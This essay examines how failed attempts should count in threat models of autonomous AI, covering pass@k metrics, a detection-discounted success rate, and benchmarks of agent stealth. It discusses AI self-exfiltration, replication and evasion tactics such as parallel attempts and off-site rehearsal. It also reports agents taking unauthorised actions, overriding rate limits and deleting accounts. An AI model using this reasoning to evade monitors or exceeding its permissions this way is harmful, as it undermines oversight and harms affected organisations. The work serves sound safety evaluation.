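# How failed attempts should count in threat models of autonomous AI: detection, lost resources and irreversible harm

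## What does a multi-attempt success rate assume about failure?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system could do serious harm if it, or a person using it, tried to. AI companies run them before releasing a new model, as do private testing firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a typical test, the model works as an agent, issuing commands on a computer, reading the results and choosing its next step until it reaches a set goal or hits a limit. The goal might be to break into a practice network or copy a protected file to another machine.

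Language models usually behave differently from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence and testers usually run a task several times. They often report the chance that the model succeeds at least once. That is a fair measure of danger when the model loses nothing by failing and nobody notices. It may be far too high for a guarded network, where one clumsy attempt can alert the security team. How much to lower the estimate depends on the consequences of failure, which differ between an AI that copies itself out of its developer's systems, one that spreads from computer to computer, and one that breaks into someone else's systems.

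### Attempts, campaigns and two metrics

An attempt is one complete run at a goal. It contains many actions, sometimes hundreds, and ends in success or failure. A campaign is a series of attempts at the same goal by the same actor, continuing until the actor succeeds, gives up or is stopped. The per-attempt success rate, written s, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. AISI estimates it on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. In May 2026 AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, given ten attempts at each of two ranges, completed "The Last Ones" six times and "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, three times. That puts s at roughly 60% and 30%, with wide margins of error because there were only ten attempts at each range.

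Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k of them succeed. Both follow from s if the attempts are identical, meaning that s is the same each time, and independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − s, two in a row fail with probability (1 − s) × (1 − s), and k in a row with probability (1 − s)^k. Every other outcome contains a success somewhere, so:

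pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

pass^k = s^k

A model with s = 5% has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of failing ten times in a row, so its pass@10 is about 40%. Over fifty attempts, the chance that every one fails drops to 8%, and pass@50 rises to 92%. The same model has a one in 400 chance of succeeding twice in a row. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes pass@k and pass^k as upper and lower bounds on performance, and treats a large gap between them as a sign that the model can do the task but not consistently.

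Real attempts are seldom identical or independent, so the formula predictably overstates the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and s^k understates the chance that all do. On the *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tasks that require an agent to move from machine to machine through a simulated company network, the best system solved 31.71% at its first attempt. The formula predicts 68% for three attempts, but the system solved 43.90%, most likely because it could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. For pass^k, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of shop-assistant tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts, where s^k would give 2%.

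*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows algebraically that if attempts share some hidden condition that moves s up or down for all of them together, pass^k is at or above the value given by its simple formula. By the same reasoning, pass@k is at or below the value given by its own simple formula. Suppose half the targets have s = 10% and the other half are impossible. The average is still 5%, but pass@50 is just under 50%, compared with 92% under the simple formula. Projecting a published average success rate over fifty attempts can therefore overstate the chance of at least one success by nearly a factor of two, even before accounting for detection.

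### From writing code to testing for danger

Pass@k began as a way to score programs that write programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted it from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues to test Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. Each of the 164 problems came with unit tests, which run the function and compare its output with the right answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Failure had no consequences in this setting, because wrong functions were discarded and each new attempt started from the same point.

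That result also depended on the unit tests to pick out the working answer. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests chose among its hundred attempts, but 44.5% when the researchers took the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability. Chen and colleagues therefore describe pass@k as the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle.

They also warn against estimating s from a few attempts and putting the estimate into the formula, which gives a biased answer. Their alternative is to make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible selections of k attempts would include a success:

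pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 1 success in 16 attempts this gives a pass@12 of 75%, while the shortcut gives 54%. The numbers 12 and 16 are not arbitrary. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the safety report that came with that model in December 2025, scores hacking puzzles by pass@12 from 16 attempts. Under the standard estimator, then, one lucky attempt in sixteen earns three quarters of full marks for a puzzle.

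*τ-bench* (2024) later introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to be right with every customer and nobody discards its mistakes. It argued that pass@k measures whether an agent can find a solution, while pass^k measures how reliable the agent is.

Testers of dangerous capabilities have mostly measured the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, because a determined attacker does not stop after one try. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supported this approach with an experiment in early 2025. Its staff hid malicious instructions in the emails and files that an AI agent was reading, and counted how often the agent obeyed them. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate across five such attacks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI limited its argument to attackers who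 can try repeatedly "without incurring significant costs". *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) likewise scores attacks on customer-service agents by the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Evaluators have not agreed on a value for k. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the values used in earlier cyber evaluations: 3 for the academic benchmark Cybench, 10 for a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1, and 30 for Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With s = 5%, those values give success rates of 14%, 40% and 79%, so the same model could look fairly harmless or quite alarming depending on k. For its cyber ranges, the GPT-5.2 card reports only "pass" or "fail", where a pass means at least one success in 16 trials. A model with s = 5% would pass such a range more than half the time.

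OpenAI departs from this practice on one test, CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with real security flaws. The GPT-5.2 system card uses pass@1 for it, partly because OpenAI considers consistency relevant to whether a model could evade defences that look for large-scale attempts. OpenAI repeats this reasoning in the GPT-5.6 system card. It therefore accepts that repeated attempts can expose an attacker, but it responds only by changing the metric for this test and does not adjust its multi-attempt figures elsewhere.

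### What the figure takes for granted

Pass@k correctly measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds in a laboratory test. Reading it as the chance that a real actor would eventually succeed requires five assumptions about failure, each of which holds in some situations.

| Assumption | A case where it holds | A case where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the failure | Guessing the password of an encrypted file on one's own disk | Guessing the password of an online account that locks and alerts its owner |
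| The failure costs little | An attempt that uses a dollar's worth of computing | An attempt that uses up the only stolen login the actor has |
| The target stays as it was | Taking apart a program on one's own machine, with a fresh copy each time | Probing a website that blocks the visitor after one suspicious request |
| The failure does no harm | Attacking a simulated network with nobody else on it | Crashing a hospital's server while failing to steal its records |
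| The actor can tell when it has succeeded | Decrypting a message, which turns into readable text | Copying out a large file that may be incomplete or a decoy |

Wei and colleagues make the most useful distinction among these cases, between stateful and non-stateful environments. A non-stateful target can be reset or exists in many identical copies, so the attacker can try again as if nothing had happened. A stateful target is changed by past interactions, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords. For stateful targets they set k = 1, so the attacker should prepare elsewhere and then gets one attempt. That seems too strict as a general rule, because a login page that locks on the fifth wrong guess has allowed four, and many failures change a target without preventing another attempt. In most real cases, the attacker gets somewhere between one attempt and unlimited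 attempts, and each failure carries some chance of ending the campaign.

The formula can also give too low a success rate. It holds s constant, but an actor may learn from its failures. In Wei and colleagues' setup, the model rewrites its own instructions after reading the record of its last failed attempt. Choosing from this and four other kinds of improvement, they could raise an agent's score on a set of beginners' hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting level, using only eight hours on a single high-end AI chip. Those puzzles are non-stateful, so the agent could learn from its failures and lost only computing time. On a live network, the defenders may also be learning from those failures.

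Wei and colleagues think that hacking gives unusually clear signals of success, because the intruder either has access or does not. They add that attackers have a financial reason to keep paying for attempts. Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for AI developers, gives a simple example in *When Success Rates Mislead*. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $100 on average, which many criminals can afford. But Irregular applies this only to attackers who try many targets. When a skilled group is after one well-defended target, a failed attempt can alert the defenders or permanently close off the way in.

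Using pass@1 instead does not remove the problem, because a single attempt can contain many failed actions. The external tests in the GPT-5.2 card allowed the model 1,000 turns per challenge. A model may spend most of those turns on wrong guesses and still be scored as a success. OpenAI says in the same card that its own cyber ranges do not represent a hardened target with defences and monitoring that could disrupt the model. AISI's results on "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" carry a similar caveat, since those networks are small and undefended and the model starts with a foothold inside. In both cases, even s was measured without anyone monitoring the network in order to intervene.

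### Three threat models and three consequences

A threat model describes who might do harm, how, and against what defences. Three threat models matter here, and the assumptions in the table hold to a different degree in each.

**Self-exfiltration** means that an AI system copies its own weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, out of its developer's control. The system has to do this from inside the developer's network, where staff can watch it and switch it off.

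**Autonomous replication** means an AI system obtains computers and runs more copies of itself without human help. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests scored as pass@10, divides replication into obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines, finding the money or computing power to run them, and keeping control of the machines.

A **cyberattack** here is a model breaking into, damaging or stealing from someone else's computers, either alone or under a person's direction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra places the model at the company's Critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

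In all three cases, a failed attempt can lead someone to stop the actor. The developer can suspend the model, the cloud company can close the account, or the victim's security team can shut the intruder out. If that happens, the campaign is over, however much money the actor has left.

An actor can also lose resources when an attempt fails, such as money, a rented server or a stolen password. The campaign continues, but with fewer attempts. An actor with $1,000 to spend on attempts at $40 each can make 25. With s = 5% per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 72%, compared with 92% for 50 attempts.

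A failed attempt can also harm others, which may not affect the actor's own prospects. For example, a failed break-in can still destroy data or take a service offline. Even attempts inside a test can reach outsiders. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had accessed the public internet during cyber evaluations by outside testers. One of those testers, AISI, had deliberately left internet access on to copy the conditions of a real attacker.

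Being stopped and losing resources both lower the actor's chance of success, which is a reason to read pass@k as too high. But pass@k can also understate the damage, because failed attempts can harm others whether or not the campaign ever succeeds. For example, an actor with s = 5% that keeps going until it succeeds or has made fifty attempts will leave between 17 and 18 failures behind it on average. If each failure did a twentieth as much damage as a success, the failures together would do nearly as much harm as the success that pass@k counts.

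## How does the risk of being caught lower the chance of eventual success?

Under pass@k, an actor gets all k attempts, however badly the earlier ones go. In practice, a defender who notices a failure may end the campaign before the actor has made them all. Accounting for this requires one more parameter, terminal detection (c), which is the chance that someone notices a failed attempt and ends the campaign in response.

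### The discounted success rate

Suppose an actor makes one attempt at a time, and s and c never change. An attempt succeeds with probability s. It fails and ends the campaign with probability (1 − s)c. Otherwise it fails and leaves the actor free to try again, which has probability

q = (1 − s)(1 − c)

To succeed on the third attempt, the actor has to fail twice without anyone stopping it and then succeed, which has probability q × q × s. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second, and so on up to attempt k gives

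chance of success within k attempts = s + qs + q²s + … + q^(k−1)s = s(1 − q^k) / (1 − q)

If c = 0, then q is just 1 − s and the formula turns back into pass@k. If c is above zero, q^k shrinks towards zero as k grows, and the chance of success levels off at a ceiling:

ceiling = s / (1 − q) = s / (s + (1 − s)c)

The actor's chance of eventual success cannot exceed this limit, no matter how many attempts the actor plans. The table uses s = 5% and a range of invented values for c.

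| c | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 50 attempts | Ceiling | Average attempts made, with no limit planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 92% | 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 39% | 80% | 84% | 17 |
| 5% | 33% | 51% | 51% | 10 |
| 10% | 27% | 34% | 34% | 7 |
| 20% | 19% | 21% | 21% | 4 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2 |

The ceiling in the second-to-last column equals s multiplied by the average number of attempts the actor makes, shown in the last column. At c = 10%, the actor makes about seven attempts on average before it succeeds or someone stops it, and at 5% per attempt, this gives a ceiling of roughly 34%. Planning fifty attempts instead of ten raises the chance of success by 52 percentage points when c = 0, but by only 7 points when c = 10%, because few campaigns last long enough to use the extra attempts.

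The same method works on a published result. If an evaluator reports a pass@10 of 50%, the simple formula implies that s is about 6.7%. A moderate risk of being caught, c = 20%, halves the chance of success within ten attempts to 25%, and c = 50% lowers it to about 13%.

The discount is much smaller for an actor that usually succeeds early. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. The range had no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so c, the chance that a failed attempt gets the actor caught, was effectively zero. If c were 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of eventual success would be at most 46% for this version and 75% for the later one that succeeded in six of ten attempts.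 Real defenders would probably also lower s, the chance that each attempt succeeds, but the comparison shows that a discount calculated for a weak model will be too large for a stronger one.

The right discount for detection also depends on whether an estimate already allows for it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack using the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage per success. If the number of attempts comes from records of what criminals did, detection has already shortened some of those campaigns, and a further discount could count it twice. If it comes from how many attempts an AI system has the resources to run, the estimate includes attempts that would never happen. The number of attempts is also hard to estimate.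 The nine cybersecurity experts Murray and colleagues consulted varied much more in their estimates of quantities, such as attempts per actor, than in their estimates of probabilities.

### Noticing an attempt and stopping it

Terminal detection combines two chances, which are easy to confuse:

c = (chance that someone notices the failed attempt) × (chance that, having noticed, they stop the campaign in time)

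Engineers who protect nuclear sites split the problem in much the same way. JAEA (2014), Japan's atomic energy agency, describes a calculation with three parts: a sensor raises the alarm, a guard interprets it correctly and alerts the response force, and the response force arrives before the intruder has finished. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, which describes software for this method, counts a detected intrusion as interrupted only if the response force arrives before the intruder finishes.

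The value of c depends on both how often a security team notices failed attempts and how often it then stops the actor in time. Suppose a hypothetical team notices 80% of failed attempts but acts in time on only a quarter of those. Its c is 20%, the same as for a hypothetical team that notices 20% of failed attempts and always stops the actor. A measure of how visible AI agents are therefore cannot substitute for c. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) provides one such measure, reporting that no model solved more than 54% of tasks without AI judges deciding it had exposed itself.

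An attacker can be detected quickly and still succeed. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.6 against simulated networks, first with no defender and then with AI agents defending. On one company network, a small model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did as defender. But alias2-mini failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out of a system it was supposed to protect. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. When Opus 4.6 defended, the number of machines lost fell by 45%.

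### How alerts add up over an attempt

An attempt contains many actions, and any of them might give the actor away. If each action has the same chance, a, of raising an alert, and each alert is independent of the others, then n actions raise at least one alert with probability

1 − (1 − a)^n

Suppose the chance that an action raises an alert, a, is 0.1%, an invented figure. The chance of at least one alert is then about 10% after 100 actions and 63% after 1,000. A thousand actions is realistic, since OpenAI's outside testers allowed GPT-5.2 that many turns per challenge. Even an actor that is very discreet at each step can therefore be more likely than not to raise an alert during a long attempt.

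*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), by the American research organisation CNA, reaches a similar result with a statistical model of how long intrusions last. In the model, intrusions ended very quickly unless the attackers were several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defenders were at detecting them at each check. The model's predicted spread of intrusion lengths also matched real-world data.

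Failed attempts probably raise more alerts than successful ones because they tend to last longer. A model stops when it reaches its goal, but if it is failing it often continues until it hits a limit. In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, the average run cost $40.18 and the average successful run cost $7.15, which implies that failed runs cost five to six times as much as successful ones on average. Cost is only a rough guide to the number of actions. But if the same ratio held for actions, a failed attempt took 1,000 of them, and each had a 0.1% chance of raising an alert, then a failure would have a 63% chance of raising at least one alert and a success about 16%.

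That 16% matters because the formula applies c only to failures. Real defenders may also interrupt an attempt that was about to succeed, which makes s lower than the laboratory figure. In this example, if every alert immediately ended the campaign, s would drop from 5% to 4.2% and the ceiling from 7.7% to 6.5%. The correction would be larger if successful attempts were as long as failed ones.

The calculation can also overstate the chance of detection, because alerts are rarely independent. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise on a copy of AISI's own cloud systems in which one basic alerting product flagged none of the AI agent's activity. If a product has no rule for a certain kind of action, it will miss that action however often it is repeated. Suppose half of all defenders would certainly notice a given attempt and the other half never would.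 The average chance of an alert is then 50% however many actions the attempt contains, and the defenders who missed the first attempt would also miss a second that failed in the same way.

### Changing the assumptions

The calculations so far cover attempts made one at a time, in view of the defender, against targets that are all equally hard and never change. The defender responds immediately to any failure it notices. The table below changes these conditions one by one, starting from s = 5% and c = 10%. All the inputs are invented. Each result is for unlimited attempts unless the row gives a number of attempts.

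| What changes | Chance of eventual success | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | None |
| Defenders respond ten attempts late | 61% | Raises it |
| Fifty attempts run at once, before anyone responds | 92% | Raises it |
| Fifty unseen rehearsals come before one live attempt | 74% | Raises it |
| Half the targets have s = 10% and half are impossible | 26% | Lowers it |
| Each failure adds one percentage point to s | 49% | Raises it |
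| Each failure halves s | 9% | Lowers it |

The range from 9% to 92% is much wider than the effect of most plausible errors in c. A single discounted figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also says how quickly defenders respond, where the attempts take place and what happens to the target after a failure.

### Late responses and parallel attempts

The response delay is the time, or the number of further attempts, between a noticeable action and the defender's intervention. If the delay lasts for d attempts, the actor gets d more attempts after the first failure that someone notices. Its overall chance becomes

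ceiling + (1 − ceiling) × pass@d

With a ceiling of 34% and ten further attempts, the chance of success is 34% plus 66% of 40%, or 61%. The same delay helps an easily noticed actor even more, raising its chance of success from 10% to 46% at c = 50%. A defender who catches one failure in ten and acts at once (34%) is therefore better off than one who catches half and acts ten attempts later (46%).

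If the actor runs its attempts in parallel, all of them may finish before anyone intervenes. If they do, the discount disappears and plain pass@k applies, so fifty simultaneous attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. AI systems are well suited to this because one operator can start many copies. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and counted roughly 1,200 agents sharing an unauthorised message board.

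Running attempts in parallel exposes the actor to a common-cause shutdown, in which one discovery or countermeasure ends many attempts at once. With c = 10% for each failure, the chance that defenders notice at least one of fifty attempts is over 99%. If they respond before the attempts finish, they may stop all of them, including the ones they had not noticed.

Both effects appear in AISI's *Incident Report* on a cyber test in July 2026. AISI had run one challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the first alert came on the morning of 28 July. Staff then ended every run within an hour, including those where agents had kept to the task. AISI says live monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

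Where failures show up also affects whether one discovery can stop the whole attack. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026), a paper on password security, points out that a central server can count failed logins and protect every user at once if the count suggests an attack. If the guesses go to users' own devices instead, each device records only a few failures, and a user who notices them can protect only that device. So c can be high or low for the same number of failures, depending on whether anyone sees them all together.

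Data on real break-ins suggest that detection can take a long time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median intruder was inside a network for 14 days before being detected, up from 11 days the year before. For espionage, and for North Korean IT workers who had got jobs inside companies, the median was 122 days. If the chance of detection were the same every day, a 14-day median would mean about 5% a day, and a 122-day median about 0.6%. An AI agent that needs an hour per attempt could make 336 attempts in 14 days. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success (s = 1%), the chance of at least one success would be 97%.

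That calculation overestimates the attacker's chance of success. Mandiant's figures describe intruders who got in, so they leave out those blocked at the start. A failed attempt may set off an alert within seconds or leave no trace that anyone looks at. The figures show that c = 10% with an immediate response would be optimistic for many organisations. Defenders also have less time to act on early warnings. The median time between one criminal group breaking in and passing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

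### Rehearsal on a private copy

Nobody on the defending side sees an attempt that takes place on the actor's own machines. If the actor has a good copy of the target, it can fail there as often as its budget allows and then make a single live attempt with whatever worked. Its chance of success is

pass@k on the copy × chance that the working method carries over to the real target

With s = 5%, fifty rehearsals and an invented 80% chance that a successful method carries over to the real target, the live attempt has a 74% chance of success. Terminal detection hardly matters here, because the defender sees one attempt at most. This kind of actor fits the rule Wei and colleagues proposed for targets that change in response to an attack, which is to prepare elsewhere and then make one live attempt. Such an actor may still be likely to succeed when k = 1, since the live attempt can have a far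 higher success rate than any of the rehearsals.

AISI's exercise on its cloud systems gives some idea of how well an attack method developed on a copy of a system can carry over to the real one. The engineers let AI models attack a staging environment, a separate copy of the research platform with no real data or users. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a five-step route to other people's data for less than £150 of computing. AISI concluded that the flaws applied equally to the live platform.

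AISI owned the platform and could copy it exactly, which few outside attackers could do. An outsider might have the same commercial software as the target but not its settings, passwords or network layout. Rehearsal therefore raises the estimate a great deal for attacks on widely available software, and much less when success depends on details only the target's owner knows. An evaluator can allow for this by applying c only to the parts of an attack that must happen on the live system.

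### Unequal targets

Targets also differ in difficulty, as in the earlier example where s was 10% for half of them and zero for the rest. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on how to spend a fixed budget of attempts, sets out the general formula:

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − sᵢ)^k

where sᵢ is the success rate on target i. The evaluator has to work out the chance of repeated failure for each target first and take the average afterwards. Averaging the success rates first hides the targets on which the actor will keep failing.

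A few very hard targets can dominate the result when k is large. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined language models making repeated attempts at mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all the problems, the failure measure fell much more slowly, following a power law. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, the average is 5%, but the chance that every attempt fails is 20% after fifty attempts and 10% after a hundred. If every target had s = 5%, those figures would be 8% and 0.6%.

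Differences between targets matter less when the risk of being caught is high. At c = 1%, the ceiling is 46% for the half-and-half targets, compared with 84% if every target had s = 5%. At c = 50%, the two ceilings are 9.1% and 9.5%. An actor that rarely gets beyond its second attempt would make few attempts on an impossible target anyway, so its prospects depend mostly on the average s at the start. An evaluator who calculates separate discounts for detection and unequal targets and then multiplies them will therefore lower the estimate too far. It is safer to calculate the discounted rate for each target and average the results.

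### What a failure leaves behind

A failed attempt can make the next one easier by leaving behind a working password, a program running on the target or notes on what the attacker found. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by RAND, an American research institute, in which Anthropic's coding agent attempted a set of practice hacking challenges using two different models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. One model built on progress another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money.

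Sperisen and colleagues warn that a system may stay open to this kind of attack if its owners only partly fix it or do not fully resolve an earlier incident. Their evidence is one observation on practice systems with no active defender, which shows that leftover access can help but not how often it would survive a real clean-up. In AISI's July incident, an agent left instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them. In both cases, the earlier attempt raised the later agent's chance of success or reduced the resources it needed, an effect that a constant s leaves out. If each failure adds one percentage point to s, the ceiling in the table rises from 34% to 49%.

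Detection can also fail to end a campaign when the intruder still has some access. A security team may delete one account and believe it has shut the intruder out, while a second account still works. The team noticed the failed attempt and responded, but the campaign continues, so the event should not count towards c.

Failures can also lead the defender to strengthen the target. If every failure halves s, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, an actor with unlimited attempts and no risk of being stopped would still have only about a 10% chance of ever succeeding. That matches the ceiling for constant s with c = 50%. A defender who fixes what each failure reveals can therefore do as well as one who catches half of all failures, even without ever identifying or expelling the attacker.

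Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured how fast AI defenders can secure a network and how well partial defence works. On an undefended network of six machines, the attacker collected all six flags, which are planted markers that prove it gained access. A single defender with control of every machine secured all six in about three minutes, and the attacker collected none. When the defender protected only the main web server, the attacker got in through a second server with the same flaw and collected four. On a network of thirty machines, the attacker collected 20 flags with no defence, between 18 and 21 when one machine had a defender, and none when all of them did.

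These experiments probably overstate what a normal security team could do. The sessions lasted an hour, and the defenders knew the network and had full control of the machines assigned to them. They also began securing the machines without waiting for an attempt to fail, so the results show how quickly a defender can lower s but are weak evidence of how often a failure would prompt one to do so. On the thirty-machine network, the defences that stopped the attacker made every server unreachable, which a business that relies on them could not tolerate for long. The partial defences are more informative about ordinary practice. A failed attempt may lead a company to repair the server that raised the alarm, but if an identical server next to it still has the same flaw, the attacker's chance of success may hardly change.

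## How often are AI agents noticed in tests?

To discount a success rate for detection, an evaluator needs to estimate c, the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and end the campaign. The most direct way would be to run an AI agent against a defended network many times and record how many of its failures led the defenders to shut it out. The main tests published so far do only part of this. In some, evaluators look for signs that the agent exposed itself, but there is no defender. Others have a defender but include only a handful of attempts, and they do not show whether noticing the attacker ended its campaign.

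### What StealthBench measures

StealthBench is the largest of these tests, with 771 valid attempts by eight models. Dawson and Wood, who both work in offensive security, based it on 11 records of AI agents making careless mistakes while looking for flaws in real companies' systems. They turned these into 14 tasks, each a small simulated web service with a flaw that an agent can exploit to get a flag. The agent can do this carefully, or in a way that leaves obvious traces or does damage.

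The agent's instructions were only to investigate the service for security problems, find the flag and write it to a file. They did not mention stealth, so the results describe how agents behave when nobody asks them to avoid detection.

Three AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) then judged each attempt. Each model read the complete log and a written standard for the task, and decided whether the agent had committed a stealth failure. The majority verdict counted. Each judge also gave a stealth score from 0 to 1.

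Dawson and Wood report three figures for each model. The safe success rate is the share of all attempts that solved the task and passed the judges. The reckless solve rate is the share that solved the task but did not pass the judges. These two rates add up to the ordinary success rate. Stealth@Solve is the average stealth score among successful attempts only.

Across all models, agents solved the task in 68.4% of attempts. They solved it without exposure in 43.8% of attempts and with exposure in 24.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of success without exposure, at 53.8%.

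The safe success rate is a poor measure of visibility because it depends on ability as well as discretion. Trinity Large Thinking, a model from the American company Arcee, tied for the lowest rate at 34.8%, mainly because it solved the task in only 47 of its 115 attempts. The judges faulted just seven of those 47 successes (15%), compared with 20 of 44 (45%) for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36% for all models together.

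That 36% is an average over tasks with very different results. On one task, agents succeeded in 70% of attempts, and the judges found exposure in every success. On another, every attempt succeeded and the judges found no exposure. Someone planning repeated attempts at a single target would therefore face a risk of exposure that is near zero or near certain more often than one near the average.

### From judged exposure to a value for c

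StealthBench's three figures describe exposure in successful attempts, while c applies to failed ones. The judges also read the logs of the 244 attempts that did not solve the task, but Dawson and Wood do not report how many of those the judges faulted.

It is risky to assume that failed attempts resemble successful ones. Failures tend to run longer, which gives an agent more chances to expose itself. But an agent may also fail because it tries very little, which leaves less to notice. Dawson and Wood suggest something like this for Trinity and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose caution seems to have kept them from both reckless and difficult actions. Dawson and Wood have published the logs and verdicts, so anyone could count the failed attempts in which an agent was exposed without running new ones.

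The timing of the exposure matters too. The judges failed one attempt in which GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the flag harmlessly but then carried on testing and altered an existing project on the simulated service. Being noticed at that point may not matter to a thief who already has the data. s would equal the safe success rate only if every exposure came before the flag and a defender always acted on it at once. If nobody is watching, s is the full 68.4%. If a defender sees some of the exposures in time, s is somewhere between those two rates.

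The judges also had a much easier job than a security team, because they had a description of what counted as a mistake and the full record of one agent's actions, with no other users' activity mixed in. Much of what they looked for also had nothing to do with detection. Only one of the benchmark's six kinds of failure is defined by setting off defensive systems. Another covers destructive actions, as when GPT-5.6 Sol changed the role of every user on a simulated service and then deleted all five accounts. A real company would probably notice that, but the judges counted such damage as a failure whether or not anyone would have noticed, so the attempt belongs under side effects at least as much as under c.

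The judges were unanimous on 88% of attempts, which shows that they applied the standards consistently but not that they were right. All three were among the eight models tested, so they may share blind spots with the agents they judged. No human expert has checked the verdicts. Dawson and Wood list this as future work, along with a comparison against the detection software that companies install on their machines.

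The neutral instructions add uncertainty in the other direction, because an operator who wanted secrecy would ask for it, and agents might then be exposed less often. It is unclear how much less often, because Dawson and Wood say that agents in the original incidents made such mistakes even when told not to.

Dawson and Wood also looked closely at eight exposed successes. In three of them, the agent hit a limit on how many requests it could send and treated it as an obstacle to get around rather than a reason to stop. An agent that behaves this way on a live network would give defenders several warnings instead of one. But Dawson and Wood picked these eight because the agents had written out their reasoning, so these cases cannot show how common the behaviour is. The test software may also have encouraged the behaviour, because it cut off any command after 30 seconds and some of the limits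 required a 60-second wait.

### One exercise, two monitoring systems

AISI ran its exercise on the staging copy of its research platform, with real defensive products set up exactly as on the live platform. The basic alerting product missed all of the agents' activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the agents' aggressive behaviour as abnormal, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

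The agents and the platform were the same for both products, so the difference in what they caught came entirely from the defender's tools. For an organisation with only the basic product, c would have been zero for this kind of attack, at least until someone noticed by other means. With the second product, c would be above zero, but it is unclear by how much because AISI does not report how many attempts the system flagged, how long it took to flag them, or whether an alert would have led staff to cut the agent off.

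One of the two flagged behaviours was repetition. If monitoring picks out repeated failures in particular, c will be low for the first failure and rise with each later one, whereas the formula for the discounted success rate keeps c fixed. The error may be small if the evaluator chooses a sensible average. For example, if s = 5% and c is 2% for the first failure, 4% for the second, 6% for the third and so on, the chance of eventual success is 34%, about the same as with a constant c of 10%.

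### Practice networks without defenders

AISI's cyber ranges produce many failed attempts but no information on whether anyone would have noticed them. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a range that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps across all ten. Since the three successes covered all 32 steps, the seven failures must have averaged about 18.

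A typical failed attempt therefore got more than halfway through the attack before it stalled. On a guarded network, defenders would have had plenty to notice by then. This network had no defenders, and AISI says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

Testers could count the actions in the logs that would have raised an alarm. That would help, but the count might not apply to an attack on a monitored network. An agent that loses nothing by triggering alerts has no reason to avoid them, and it might behave differently if alerts had consequences. Since defences also affect s, testers would have to measure both values again on a monitored network.

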